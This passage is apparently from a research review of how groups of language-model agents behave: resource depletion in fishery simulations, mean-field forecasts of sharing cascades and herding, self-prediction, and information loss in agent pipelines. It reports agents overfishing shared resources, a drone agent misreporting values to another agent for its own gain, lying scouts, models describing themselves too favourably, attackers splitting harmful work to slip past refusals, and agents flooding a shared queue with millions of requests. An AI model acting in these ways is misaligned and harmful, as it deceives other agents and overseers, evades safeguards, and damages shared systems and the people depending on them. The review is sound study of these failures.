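| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60 | 60 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 60 | 60 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 0 |

The lake lasted in 29 of 40 runs, so collapse is less common than in 2024. Haiku 4.5's agents emptied it in under three months on average. Mistral Large 3's agents never overfished, but most of them dropped out because they caught too little. It has become rare for a single agent to take more than the whole group's sustainable catch, which happened in about 1% of harvests at most in Rehm's runs. Most overfishing now comes from several moderate catches that add up to too much, which no agent would notice by checking only its own catch.

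Most of these are their makers' smaller models, so the results say little about the strongest models of late 2026.

The same failure appears more clearly when the agents can't talk to each other. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (*Theory of Scene*, 2026) ran the three GovSim scenarios on Qwen3.5-35B, a fairly small model from February 2026, with no messages between agents. The fishery lasted 5.6 months on average and the river only 1.4.

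Yuan and colleagues also tried three methods in which each agent first predicts what the others will do. They argue that this backfires, because an agent that expects the others to fish has a reason to fish first. Their results only partly support this. In the fishery, one method cut survival to 3.5 months, but the other two raised it to 7.6 and 9.7. In their own method, which reached 11.9 months, each agent works out from the rules whether the group has to divide the resource, and then takes its share. This is close to asking what would happen if everyone did the same, but the agent has to work out for itself how much to take.

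### When one agent takes more

The forecast is wrong when the agents differ. Curvo and colleagues mixed GPT-4o-mini, which overfishes, with DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't. One GPT-4o-mini agent among four DeepSeek agents did no lasting harm, because it cut its catch after the others objected. With two GPT-4o-mini agents and three DeepSeek agents, the fish stock survived in one run in three. With three or more GPT-4o-mini agents, it collapsed almost at once, usually before any agent could object.

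A single large catch lowers the amount every agent can sustainably take. If four agents take 10 tons each and one takes 20, the lake recovers only to 80 tons, and the sustainable catch drops from 10 tons each to 8. If the group then agrees on 10 tons each, it empties the lake in the fourth month. The DeepSeek agents avoided this by catching less when necessary. Groups of four GPT-4-turbo agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent lasted less than four months on average, and may have made this mistake.

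Piatti and colleagues gave four GPT-4o agents three months to settle into a routine, then added a newcomer instructed to make money and not to care whether any fish were left. The survival rate across the three scenarios fell from 53% to 33%. All the extra failures were in the pasture and river scenarios. The fishery survived every time, though the agents' catches were less equal. In one run, the newcomer took a large amount in its first month, then cut back after the others talked to it.

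If talking fails, the others need to forecast what this particular agent will do. Suppose the newcomer takes 30 tons every month. If the other four take 10 tons each, which would be sustainable if everyone did it, the lake runs out of fish in the second month. To keep it full, they would have to take 5 tons each and let the newcomer earn six times as much as any of them. A correct forecast therefore lets them save the lake, but only by rewarding the agent that endangers it. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) describes a harsher version in which one agent has the right to take everything left in the pool, so restraint by the others cannot protect it.

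### When equal shares are the wrong answer

In some situations, every action looks bad if everyone does it. Yuan and colleagues had two copies of a model pick coloured balls without talking. A ball counted only if exactly one agent chose it, so the agents got nothing if they both chose the same colour. The robots deciding whether to enter the loading platform faced the same problem, as do agents that all send jobs to one queue.

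Agents can avoid this problem by asking what would happen if everyone followed a rule that can assign different agents different actions. For example, the leader could start at the top of the list and the follower at the bottom. This works only if something distinguishes the agents. When the two copies had identical descriptions and no randomness in their answers, even Yuan and colleagues' best method finished the task in only 0.7% of runs. Calling one "leader" and the other "follower" raised this to 100%.

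A shrinking lake can also make equal shares fail. In one of Rehm's scenarios, the lake's capacity falls to 56 tons, which allows a sustainable catch of 28 tons, enough to feed four agents at 7 tons each but not five. If all five take 7 tons each, the lake runs out. If they split the sustainable catch equally, each gets 5.6 tons and they all starve. In 40 runs, no group kept all five agents alive for the year.

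In a milder scenario, the lake's capacity falls to 65 tons. The group can barely survive if it catches extra fish early and saves them, but this requires planning months ahead, and the sentence Piatti and colleagues added covers only the next month. GPT-5.4 Mini's agents, which had taken 7 tons each in the stable lake with perfect results, failed every time in this scenario. Catching 35 tons a month, they reduced the stock from 65 tons to 60, 50 and then 30, and emptied the lake in the fourth month.

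Rehm also let agents write laws as short computer programs and vote on them. In the stable lake, the share of runs in which the lake lasted and nobody starved rose from 52.5% to 75%, though after correcting for the number of comparisons, this could still be chance. In the lake that shrank to 56 tons, the share reached only 2.5%. Agents often proposed expelling members, which could have saved the rest, but then voted against it. In a separate test, one such law passed 8% of the time when the removal was immediate and voters could see who would have to leave, and 55% of the time when the removal would come later and the ballot did not show who it would be. Most voters in the second case mentioned the removal in their reasons, so they had not overlooked it.

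Turning on extended reasoning raised survival without starvation from 2.5% to 27.5%, always by expelling members, though *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which stronger reasoning did not reliably lead to cooperation. A shared reserve of 100 tons also raised survival to 27.5%, mostly with all five agents still in the group. The lake provides 7 tons a month less than five agents need, so the reserve could cover the gap for 14 months. The agents could see the reserve and only had to pass a law to share it out, but 29 of the 40 groups still failed.

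## Forecasting a population of language-model agents from one agent's answers

Researchers ran the whole group of fishery agents to learn whether they would empty their lake. For some groups, researchers can forecast the outcome with less computation by questioning one agent. They describe a situation to the agent, such as "three of the ten accounts you follow have shared this post", record its answer, and repeat the question a few hundred times. The share of each answer gives the value of the agent's response function for that situation. After measuring every situation the agents may meet, the researchers can calculate what a whole population will do without calling the language model again. Engineers similarly predict stop-and-go waves from one car's cruise-control rule.

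The method suits language models better than people. A person remembers earlier questions and may behave differently in a laboratory, but a model without memory responds to a given prompt with the same probabilities in a test and in a group.

### How a small majority grows

Mean-field theory simplifies the calculation by letting every agent respond to the average of the group, so that nobody has to track who influences whom. Suppose agents choose between options A and B, and a share $x$ of the others favours A. An agent then chooses A with probability

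$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(2x-1)}}$$

where $\beta$ sets how strongly it follows the majority. The table starts with 55% of a very large group favouring A and lets everyone choose again each round.

| Round | Share for A, $\beta=1$ | Share for A, $\beta=3$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 55% |
| 1 | 52.5% | 57.4% |
| 2 | 51.2% | 61.0% |
| 5 | 50.2% | 79.1% |
| 10 | 50.0% | 92.7% |

At $\beta=1$, an agent that sees 55% for A chooses A only 52.5% of the time, so the majority shrinks. At $\beta=3$, the same majority grows to about 93%, and a group that starts at 45% ends at about 7%. Both final shares are self-consistent forecasts, like the operator's forecast of 60 at the loading platform, because agents that see either share choose A at that same rate. An even split is self-consistent too, but at $\beta=3$ any chance majority grows. Near an even split, each round multiplies the majority's lead by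 $\beta/2$, so a small lead grows only if $\beta$ is above 2.

An agent tested alone has nobody to follow, so it chooses A half the time whatever $\beta$ is. Both kinds of agent would therefore pass a check for bias. To tell them apart, the tester has to show them a majority. If 60% of the others favour A, the first kind chooses A 55% of the time and the second 65%.

When $\beta$ is close to 2, a small change in $\beta$ can change the forecast a lot. Agents with $\beta=1.9$ and agents with $\beta=2.1$ differ by at most about two percentage points in how likely they are to choose A. Yet a group with $\beta=1.9$ stays evenly split, while a group with $\beta=2.1$ moves to about 69% or 31% choosing A.

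Some real agents may be close to that borderline. In *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026) studied agents that wrote on a wiki nobody had built for them. An agent's probability of choosing an option was close to that option's share of what the agent could see, mainly on the page in front of it. If the probability matched the share exactly, each option's share would stay the same on average, and chance would decide where the group ended up.

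### A post spreading through a thousand agents

*Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026) tested the method on simulated social networks of 1,000 agents, all running a small open model, Mistral 7B. A few randomly chosen agents start by sharing a political post. Once any of the accounts an agent follows have shared the post, the agent receives a prompt saying how many have, and answers yes or no to sharing it too. An agent that declines is asked again whenever more of the accounts it follows share the post. The run ends when no new agents share the post in a round.

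The response function here, $f(m,k)$, is the probability that an agent shares a post when $m$ of its $k$ contacts have shared it. Baumann and Starnini asked each question 200 times, for agents with up to 155 contacts, which took about two million queries per post.

Because agents can reconsider, the forecast needs the chance that an agent has shared by the time $m$ contacts have:

$$F(m,k)=1-\prod_{m'=1}^{m}\bigl(1-f(m',k)\bigr)$$

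Suppose an agent is asked whether it would share each time another of its contacts has shared, and it says yes with probability 0.1 after the first contact, 0.3 after the second and 0.5 after the third. The chance that it has shared by the third question is $1-0.9\times0.7\times0.5$, or about 69%, although it says yes to that question only half the time.

The rest is a mean-field calculation that keeps track of how many contacts agents have. Let $q$ be the chance that a given contact has shared, and $\rho_0$ the share of agents that start the spread. Then

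$$q=\rho_0+(1-\rho_0)\sum_k q_k\,R(k,q)$$

where $q_k$ is the chance that a contact has $k$ contacts of its own, and $R(k,q)$ is the chance that such an agent shares if each of its other contacts has shared with probability $q$. $R$ comes from $F$. Starting at $q=0$ and repeatedly feeding the result back in gives the point where the spread stops.

The calculation closely matched the full simulations on three kinds of network, including the number of agents who had to share a post at the start for it to spread widely. One post, about defunding the police, spread slightly earlier than predicted. Baumann and Starnini acknowledge that good agreement was to be expected. The agents had no memory and saw only the post and two numbers, so the measurement covered everything they could respond to.

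### Why the number of contacts matters

These agents did not respond to the fraction of their contacts who had shared, although a simpler forecast would assume that they did. An agent shared with a probability of at most 1% when 2 of its 10 contacts had shared, but with a probability between 20% and 94%, depending on the post, when 20 of 100 had. The table shows when an agent became more likely than not to share.

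| Accounts followed | Fraction that must have shared | Number that must have shared |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28–34% | about 6–7 |
| 50 | 18–29% | about 9–15 |
| 152 | 8–12% | about 12–18 |

The agents therefore needed neither a fixed fraction nor a fixed number of their contacts to share first. To find how much error ignoring this causes, Baumann and Starnini averaged the measured curves over all the numbers of contacts in the network and gave every agent the average curve. The error was largest on a network with a few very well-connected hubs. Most agents there have three to five contacts, and only 11% have ten or more, but that 11% supplies 94% of the weight in the average. These agents also need a smaller fraction of their contacts to share first. The averaged forecast therefore predicted that posts would spread widely from almost any start, whereas in the full simulations between 6% and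 15% of agents had to share at the start before a post reached half the network. Across different starting fractions, the forecast of a post's final reach was wrong by an average of 17 to 38 percentage points.

A plain average of the curves is a weak baseline because it counts one hub as much as hundreds of ordinary agents. Weighting each curve by the number of agents it applies to still left an error of at least 2.9 points for every post and network.

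The forecast can also underestimate how far a post will spread. An agent with one sharer among three contacts shared a post on gun rights 82% of the time, compared with at most 23% for the other posts. On a sparse network, where agents have two contacts on average, the gun-rights post could start with 1.6% of agents and reach 73%. The averaged forecast missed this spread entirely. No standard correction can fix the error, because its direction depends on how the post is worded.

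These results come from one model, one prompt and four posts. An agent that has a memory or reads its contacts' arguments responds to more than two numbers, and each additional input makes the table of measurements larger.

### Opinions that harden in a group

In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) studied agents that do read arguments. They ran 9,600 communities of 32 agents, each with its own persona or expertise, on four models, most of them small. The agents chose between two answers to a maths problem, or between agreeing and disagreeing with a political statement. Over eight rounds, they exchanged short messages with contacts labelled friendly or unfriendly and could change their answers.

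The model of an agent is the same S-shaped curve as in the example above. The agent agrees with probability $1/(1+e^{-h})$, where

$$h=g+a\,(\text{friendly contacts for}-\text{against})+b\,(\text{unfriendly contacts for}-\text{against})$$

and $g$ is the agent's own leaning. El and colleagues did not interview agents one at a time. They fitted the numbers to recorded changes of opinion inside groups, so the method needs some group runs before it can predict others.

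The fitted $a$ was between 0.99 and 3.03. At those values, an undecided agent with one friendly contact who agrees would also agree 73% to 95% of the time. The fitted $b$ was never above 0.73, but it was positive in six of eight cases, so agents usually moved slightly towards even their unfriendly contacts. Because so little pushed the agents apart, most groups moved towards consensus. On maths problems, this fixed a wrong majority more often than it spoiled a correct one. On political statements, three of the four models drifted to the right.

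To check how close the groups were to staying undecided, the researchers added randomness to the fitted rule until the group's average opinion swung most widely, which is like lowering $\beta$ from 3 to 2 in the earlier example. Every combination of model and question type was on the side where opinions harden.

Predicting that no agent ever changes its mind scores 50% for a single round. The model scored 75% to 86% one round ahead, and 61% to 77% when it predicted all eight rounds from the opening opinions alone. It also worked on a mixed group of 64 agents running GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scoring 67% to 70% over all rounds. But on maths problems with Gemma, a version in which agents followed only the overall average scored within about a percentage point of the full model over all rounds.

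The model predicted how often each kind of outcome occurs, such as a majority switching sides, to within about three to five points on average. It was worse at predicting the outcome for a particular group, since reruns with identical personas, contacts and questions often ended differently.

### Better individual predictions, worse group forecasts

A forecaster can predict individual agents better than another forecaster does and still predict the group worse. Suppose half the agents in a group will each choose A with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.1, so on average 50% of the group chooses A. A forecaster who gives every agent a probability of 0.5 can't tell the agents apart but gets the group average right. A second forecaster gives the first half 0.95 and the second half 0.3. These probabilities are much closer to the true ones for each agent, but both are too high,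 so the second forecaster predicts that 62.5% of the group will choose A.

*Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies* (Itkin, 2026) tested predictive models on 9,455 of the histories from *Physics of Agents*. One model used the group's average opinion, and another also used the opinions of each agent's contacts. The extra information improved predictions for individual agents in all 16 settings. It improved the best estimate for the group in 14, though in most of these the gain was too small to be sure of.

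The clearest reversal involved Llama agents, political statements and a kind of network absent from the models' training data. "Individual error" below is log loss, which penalises confident wrong predictions most. Group error is the average gap in opinion on a scale from −1 to 1, so an error of 0.5 equals 25 percentage points of the group.

| What the model uses | Individual error | Group error |
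|---|---|---|
| No information about others | 0.224 | 0.171 |
| The group's average opinion | 0.183 | 0.421 |
| The contacts' opinions too | 0.145 | 0.531 |

Itkin picked this case afterwards for its clarity, so it is not typical. More generally, adding past opinions improved individual predictions in 15 of 16 settings but brought no measurable gain for the group on average.

One reason is that a model gets the true opinions from the previous round when it predicts individuals, but has to work from its own earlier predictions when it forecasts a group, so mistakes in the same direction add up. Itkin's models were simpler than the one El and colleagues used, so this doesn't refute their model, but it does mean that a forecaster has to test a group forecast against real groups.

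### How many agents there are

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) measured the response function more completely. In their game, two agents picked at random each choose one of two words, gaining 100 points if they match and losing 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five encounters. That allows only 1,365 different memories, so the researchers read off the model's probability of choosing each word for each memory. They then used these probabilities to simulate groups of any size.

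Groups of agents with no initial preference could still develop a strong one, perhaps because an agent that first chooses evenly between two words can later adopt one more readily than the other. Groups sometimes reversed the individual preference. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". With "her" and "his", individual agents behaved almost identically across four models, but Qwen and Phi groups settled on "her", while GPT-4o and Llama groups settled on "his".

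In a small group, early luck can make either word win. In larger groups chance averages out, and above a certain size the same word wins every time. That size was 2 when Llama agents chose between "short" and "tall", but about 10,000 when Qwen agents chose between "Black" and "White". Mean-field theory predicts the outcome in groups well above that size. Below it, a forecaster can only give odds, and a test with 20 agents may be a poor guide to a deployment with 20,000.

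### When early choices decide the outcome

Large groups can also be unpredictable if agents see a running total of the group's recommendations. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, tested 168,480 agents across 13 models. Each agent in turn looked at 48 song titles, chose four, read their lyrics and decided which songs to recommend. For each model, one group saw no totals. Another sixteen groups, with 720 agents each, saw how many recommendations every song had so far, and eight of these groups also saw the most recommended songs listed first.

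All 13 models moved away from the choices they made independently, and parallel groups of the same model often favoured different songs. When the popular songs were listed at the top, the first 30 agents' choices predicted later popularity better than the songs' independent appeal did, for every model. Someone who knew the response function exactly could predict that a few songs would get most of the recommendations, but would have to watch the first agents choose to know which songs.

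In a 2006 experiment with people, the groups' rankings moved back towards independent taste in 15 of 16 cases. The language models' rankings moved back much less consistently. The models' choices also departed further from independent ones than people's did, about four times as far when popular songs were listed first. The comparison is rough because the people listened to different songs and downloaded them. Models with higher scores on general benchmarks herded less, and GPT-5 came close to the human figure, so part of the problem may fade as models improve.

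### What an agent would need to make the forecast itself

Researchers made all these forecasts from outside the group. They knew the network and the starting state, and they could ask a model the same question as often as they liked. An agent deciding whether to share a post sees only its own contacts.

To make the same calculation, an agent would need a description of the network, a list of who had already shared, and the other agents' response functions. If they all run the same model with the same instructions, it could measure its own response function instead by sending the question to fresh copies of itself. If nobody has more than ten contacts, there are 55 combinations of $m$ and $k$, so 200 queries for each makes 11,000. That is a lot for one decision about a post, but a designer could run the queries once and give every agent the results. A short program could then do the calculation.

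The population is harder to predict when the other agents also have forecasts. An agent may answer differently once its prompt includes "this post will reach 70% of the network". If every agent gets the forecast, the researcher has to measure the responses again with the forecast in the prompt, and look for a forecast that stays correct after the agents read it. An agent told to maximise engagement may also share a harmful post because it is forecast to spread.

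### Asking a model what it would do

An agent could skip the measurements if it could predict its own behaviour. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested this on nine sets of behaviour, such as giving up a correct answer under pressure. Models predicted how often they would behave in these ways in different conditions. The researchers then calculated the correlation between the predictions and the models' actual behaviour, where 1 would be perfect and 0 useless.

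| Source of the prediction | Correlation with actual behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, asked the same about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models' measured behaviour, averaged | 0.53 |

The models' answers seem to reflect a little knowledge of AI assistants in general and almost none specific to the models themselves. The largest models did no better. The models also described themselves too favourably, reporting less harmful behaviour than they predicted for AI agents in general. Every member of a group of copies would share that error, so a forecast based on such answers would probably be too optimistic.

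Other researchers have found that models have some self-knowledge. *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) reports that models predict their own outputs, such as the fifth word of their next answer, better than other models can. GPT-5.2 could also partly predict, without reasoning first, which side of an ethical dilemma it would choose after reasoning. In *Looking Inward* (2024), models trained to predict their own behaviour predicted it better than a stronger model trained on the same facts did. Blandfort and Pawar found that such training also changes the behaviour, so the model's predictions partly describe how it behaved before the training. These findings may all be right, because predicting one's next few words is different from predicting how often one will give in to pressure, and a group forecast needs the latter.

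A model may correctly describe how to behave and then behave differently. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that GPT-4o gives almost exactly even odds when asked for a fair coin's probabilities. When asked to flip the coin, it strays so far from even odds that one side must come up about 97% of the time. If the robots at the loading platform ran such a model and each had to go with probability 0.48, nearly all of them might make the same choice, so they would need a separate random number generator. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), several models playing a game about a shared risk correctly ranked two choices and changed the ranking as the risk changed, but kept contributing the same amount.

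No published study appears to have tested whether a language model can forecast what a group of its own copies will do. Some work comes close. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) has copies of a model choose once without communicating, but it scores how well they coordinate. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) records whether a model mentions that the other player may be its copy. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) sets out a theory of agents that use a model of themselves to predict others. In the fishery, some agents guessed what the others would catch, but the experiment mainly measured how long the fish lasted.

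Researchers could use the word game as a simple test by asking a model which word 24 copies of itself would settle on, then comparing its answer with the words the simulated groups chose. They should also ask a different model the same question, since a correct answer might reflect only general knowledge of how AI agents behave.

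## Pipelines in which each agent sees only its own step

An agent that has to predict copies of itself can question itself, but this doesn't help when the danger depends on facts that only other agents have. That often happens in a pipeline of language-model agents, where one agent (the planner or orchestrator) divides a task into parts and other agents carry them out side by side or one after another. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) gives claims processing as an example of work an organisation might hand to such a pipeline. One agent could read the claim, the next could check it against the policy, and the last could prepare the payment. The last agent might see an approved amount and a bank account but not the claim itself.

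Splitting the work keeps each agent's input short and lets designers limit what each agent can access. It also makes it harder for agents, however capable, to see the relevant facts.

### When safe and dangerous look the same

Let $s$ be a safe situation and $s'$ a dangerous one. Let $o_i(s)$ be everything agent $i$ has to go on in situation $s$, including its instructions and the messages it has received, and let its policy $\pi_i$ give the probability of each action $a$. If $o_i(s)=o_i(s')$, then for every action

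$$\pi_i(a\mid o_i(s))=\pi_i(a\mid o_i(s'))$$

An agent that halts the work in 90% of the dangerous cases therefore also halts it in 90% of the safe cases that look the same. A more intelligent model would have a different policy, but it would still halt equally often in both kinds of case. *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) includes this limit in its formal description of a group by giving each agent an information partition, which sorts all possible situations into sets that the agent cannot tell apart. A robotaxi at a dark crossroads could not tell whether the queue for remote staff was short or long, because the street looked the same either way.

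Suppose one agent sets the valve that lets water into a tank, another sets the valve that lets it out, and each sees only its own valve.

| Inlet | Outlet | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Open | Safe |
| Open | Closed | Tank overflows |
| Closed | Open | Tank runs dry |
| Closed | Closed | Safe |

If each valve is equally likely to be open or closed, independently of the other, each of the four rows has a probability of one quarter. An inlet agent that has opened its valve knows it is in one of the first two rows, where the probability of danger is one half. If it has closed its valve, it is in one of the last two rows, where the probability is also one half. The same reasoning applies to the outlet agent, so neither agent learns anything about the danger from its own valve.

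One message is enough to fix a mismatch. If the outlet agent reports that its valve is closed, the inlet agent can close its own. Only one agent should adjust, because if both report a mismatch and both switch, they swap settings and still don't match.

Without a message, the agents can act only on the probability of danger. If an accident is a hundred times as bad as a shutdown, each agent should shut the system down when that probability is one half. But they would then shut it down every time, including the half of cases in which nothing was wrong.

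Knowing the other agent's habits can help an agent predict the danger better, though not with certainty. If each valve is open 90% of the time, an agent with an open valve estimates a 10% chance of danger, and one with a closed valve estimates a 90% chance.

Some dangers can't be predicted until every relevant fact is known. Suppose ten agents each set a switch to on or off at random, and the system fails if an odd number are on. An agent that knows nine of the ten settings still puts the chance of failure at one half. It can work out that it needs to ask about the tenth switch, but it can't deduce how that switch is set.

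### Why permission to talk is not enough

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment on whether agents pass on such facts when they are free to talk. Groups of four agents discussed two options, in scenarios such as hiring someone or buying a property, and then voted. The facts given to all four agents favoured the worse option, while facts given only to individual agents showed that the other was better. Psychologists call this a hidden profile.

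In 400 episodes per model, groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose the better option about 85% of the time, while groups running the other models did so between 17% and 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. Most models' groups did worse than the 50% expected by chance because the shared facts favored the worse option and discussion rarely corrected this.

Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, looked more closely at what goes wrong. In one of their tasks, four agents choose between three places of refuge. They all know that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill, and that the other two places, West City and East Town, have supplies or shelter ready. Each agent also knows one thing that the others don't:

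- The river is just below the bridge to West City.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town.
- A massive fire is blocking the truck.

Neither the high river nor the dam rules out the bridge alone, but together they do. The truck and the fire rule out the tunnel in the same way. North Hill, which people can still reach by road, is the right answer, but no agent can work this out alone.

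Across 65 tasks and 15 models, groups reached 30.1% accuracy after discussion, compared with 80.7% for single agents with all the facts. Most of the tasks were selected because GPT-4.1 agents usually solved them with all the facts and usually failed without them. The gap therefore shows how well agents handle hidden profiles, but it doesn't measure how often they will encounter them in practice.

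More discussion did not solve the problem. In three tasks with GPT-4.1, groups were right 11% of the time after 5 rounds, 23% after 15 and 13% after 20. Telling the agents to share all their information raised accuracy only to 47%. Larger groups generally did worse, though groups of six did better than groups of five, and Li and colleagues used only five tasks for each size above four.

They then compared several ways of running the discussion on 18 tasks. The table shows the percentage of correct decisions.

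| Discussion | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Free discussion | 3.7 | 17.3 |
| An extra agent summarises what has come up | 24.1 | 71.3 |
| Structured exchange | 80.0 | 72.7 |
| All facts disclosed at the start | 92.6 | 98.2 |

In the structured exchange, each agent gave one or two relevant facts and one reason why the leading option might be wrong. After two such rounds, each agent summarised the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty, then voted. Nobody told the agents that they had different facts.

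The agents could therefore combine the facts once they had them, but they mostly failed to bring them up. An agent doesn't know which of its facts the others lack, and the others already know most of what it could mention. In the refuge task, each agent has seven shared facts and one private one. If each mentions one fact at random, a round of four contributions contains an average of 0.5 private facts. The group may agree on an answer before anyone mentions the remaining private facts, and then the agents have little reason to keep looking.

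People have the same difficulty. *Consilience* (2026) cites an analysis of many earlier experiments, which found that human groups talked much more about information all members had than about information only one member had. In the three tasks that Li and colleagues also gave to people, groups were right 38.5% of the time after talking, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts from the start.

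Encouraging disagreement doesn't reliably help. When Li and colleagues told one agent in a GPT-4.1 group to argue against the others, accuracy rose from 23% to 49%, but the same change cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from 89% to 31%. Having agents share all their facts worked for both models, but these tasks involve only a few facts, and an agent halfway through a software project may have thousands. It would have to choose which ones to pass on, and agents found that choice hard.

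### What goes wrong in pipelines

Agents in a pipeline often have less chance to talk than the groups in these experiments. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied 1,642 records of work by seven multi-agent systems, several of which had a planner that gave tasks to workers. Failure rates ranged from 41% to 86.7%. They sorted the failures into 14 types. About 44% were failures of system design, such as agents repeating steps or failing to stop when they should. About 32% came from problems between agents, and about 24% from missing or faulty checks of the result.

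Failing to ask for clarification made up about 7% of the failures and withholding information only about 1%, but missing facts may also have caused failures that the researchers counted under other types, such as a faulty check by an agent that had never seen the original request. Two of the fixes they tried raised success rates by 9.4 and 15.6 percentage points. The models date from the time of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, so failure rates on the same tasks are probably lower today.

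Huang and colleagues ran small experiments on particular kinds of failure. In one, a user sent a travel planner an ambiguous request, such as a trip to "Springfield", a name many towns share. The planner wrote an itinerary and passed it to four booking agents. In a similar pipeline for share trading, one agent turned the user's request into orders and two others executed them. GPT-4o always asked for clarification when it received such requests directly, but in four scenarios with three runs each, it never asked when it was the first agent in a pipeline.

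In two of the scenarios, including the one about Springfield, the later agents received too little context to notice the ambiguity. They couldn't tell whether the user had named a particular Springfield. In the other two, they could have noticed the problem but went ahead anyway, so better reasoning might have helped there. In the first two, the first agent would have had to ask the user or pass on the original request.

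Facts can also disappear a little at a time. In another experiment by Huang and colleagues, an engineer agent summarised a technical report on a product, a designer agent turned the summary into an advertisement, and a manager agent polished it. Only the engineer saw the report. GPT-5 scored how far the advertisement had drifted from the report, from 1 (no drift) to 10 (pure invention). The average scores for five products ranged from 5.7 to 7.3. A score in the lower part of that range means that the advertisement left out an important limit, for example by calling a device that is waterproof in a pool "beach-ready". The manager had no way to notice the omission, since a false claim can read exactly like a true one.

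Agents late in a pipeline sometimes choose a wrong answer even when they have seen the correct one. In a medical pipeline, one agent recommended the treatment in the guidelines, and the next, playing a senior doctor with strong biases, recommended a worse one. The last two agents, an auditor and a summariser, chose the right treatment in all ten runs when nobody mentioned the doctor's standing. They chose the wrong treatment in all ten runs when their instructions described the doctor as highly experienced, even though the instructions also warned that authorities can be wrong. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a milder case, in which the later stages of a forecasting pipeline gave a confident probability without checking that the earlier stages had found real evidence.

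### Should every agent see the whole task?

If the manager agent had seen the technical report, it could have put the missing limits back into the advertisement. Seeing the whole task can also help an agent recognise a harmful request. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* reports that, for some kinds of task, dividing the roles weakens the warning signs each agent sees. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, the attackers split harmful work into parts that looked harmless.

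*The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) gives a rough measure of how much seeing the whole plan can help. An orchestrator refused 5 of 80 risky tasks when it handed them out in small steps and 15 when it had to describe the whole job at once, though it still let most of them through. It received the same requests in both cases, so the improvement came from putting the plan together in one place.

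Showing everything to every agent weakens privacy. In the claims pipeline, the agent that checks a medical report doesn't need the bank account, and the one that pays the claim doesn't need the diagnosis. Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025) warn in *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* that protected information can leak even when every agent obeys its own access limits, because someone can reconstruct it from their combined outputs. Giving every agent full access increases the risk by removing those limits.

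Full sharing also takes more computing. Suppose each agent in a chain of ten writes 2,000 words. If each reads only the previous agent's output, they read 18,000 words in all, compared with 90,000 if each reads everything written so far. With a hundred agents, the totals are 198,000 and 9.9 million, so full sharing requires 50 times as much reading. For this reason, Huang and colleagues reject the idea that full sharing is the best answer to drift.

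Letting workers read the user's request can also lead to duplicated work. In one experiment, an allocator divided a market report among three workers, and the average duplication score rose from 3.2 to 4.3 when the workers could also read the request. Almost all of the rise came from one of the three versions of the request, for which two workers would have been enough. With the clearest version, the average was the same whether or not the workers could read the request.

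An agent that reads more messages also reads more false ones. Bisconti and colleagues note that densely connected agents coordinate quickly but also spread errors quickly, and that an agent may treat text from another agent as an instruction. In the valve example, if the inlet agent matches whatever setting it hears, an honest outlet agent that misreports its setting 10% of the time still reduces the danger from 50% without messages to 10%. An outlet agent that always lies raises the danger to 100%.

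Anthropic tested how well agents cope with a liar. A listener made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scouts. One scout sometimes lied, and the listener had to notice this without being warned, but it could catch the liar by comparing the scouts' overlapping reports. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 still made the right choice about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. Making agents more trusting would help them accept a true fact that only one agent has, but would also make them easier to deceive.

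However, a wider view can sometimes protect an agent from lies. In an experiment by Huang and colleagues, one drone had a map and told a second drone what each target was worth. The first drone was also trying to get a high score for itself, and it misreported 56% of the values on average. The second drone could have checked the values if it had been given its own copy of the map. So it matters whether an agent sees the original source or only more messages about it.

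For most pipelines, a better compromise is to send each agent the user's original request and the few facts its decision depends on, and to have one agent with wider access check the result. The extra reading then grows in proportion to the number of agents, and the bank details can stay with the agents that need them. But the designer has to know which facts matter, which is easy for two valves and much harder for a large software project. When the parts of a task depend closely on one another, it may be better not to divide it at all. *When to Use Subagents* (2026) finds that a single agent often does better on such tasks, and that splitting tends to help when the parts have few links between them.

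## Language-model agents on shared computers

Agents in a pipeline often fail because one of them lacks a fact that another has. Agents that work on the same computers can often see what the others are doing, so they have a better chance of foreseeing trouble, but they may still go ahead when they do.

In one experiment Anthropic published in August 2026, agents had to get jobs through a queue on a system with limited capacity, and some had no way to agree on an order. They soon wrote programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

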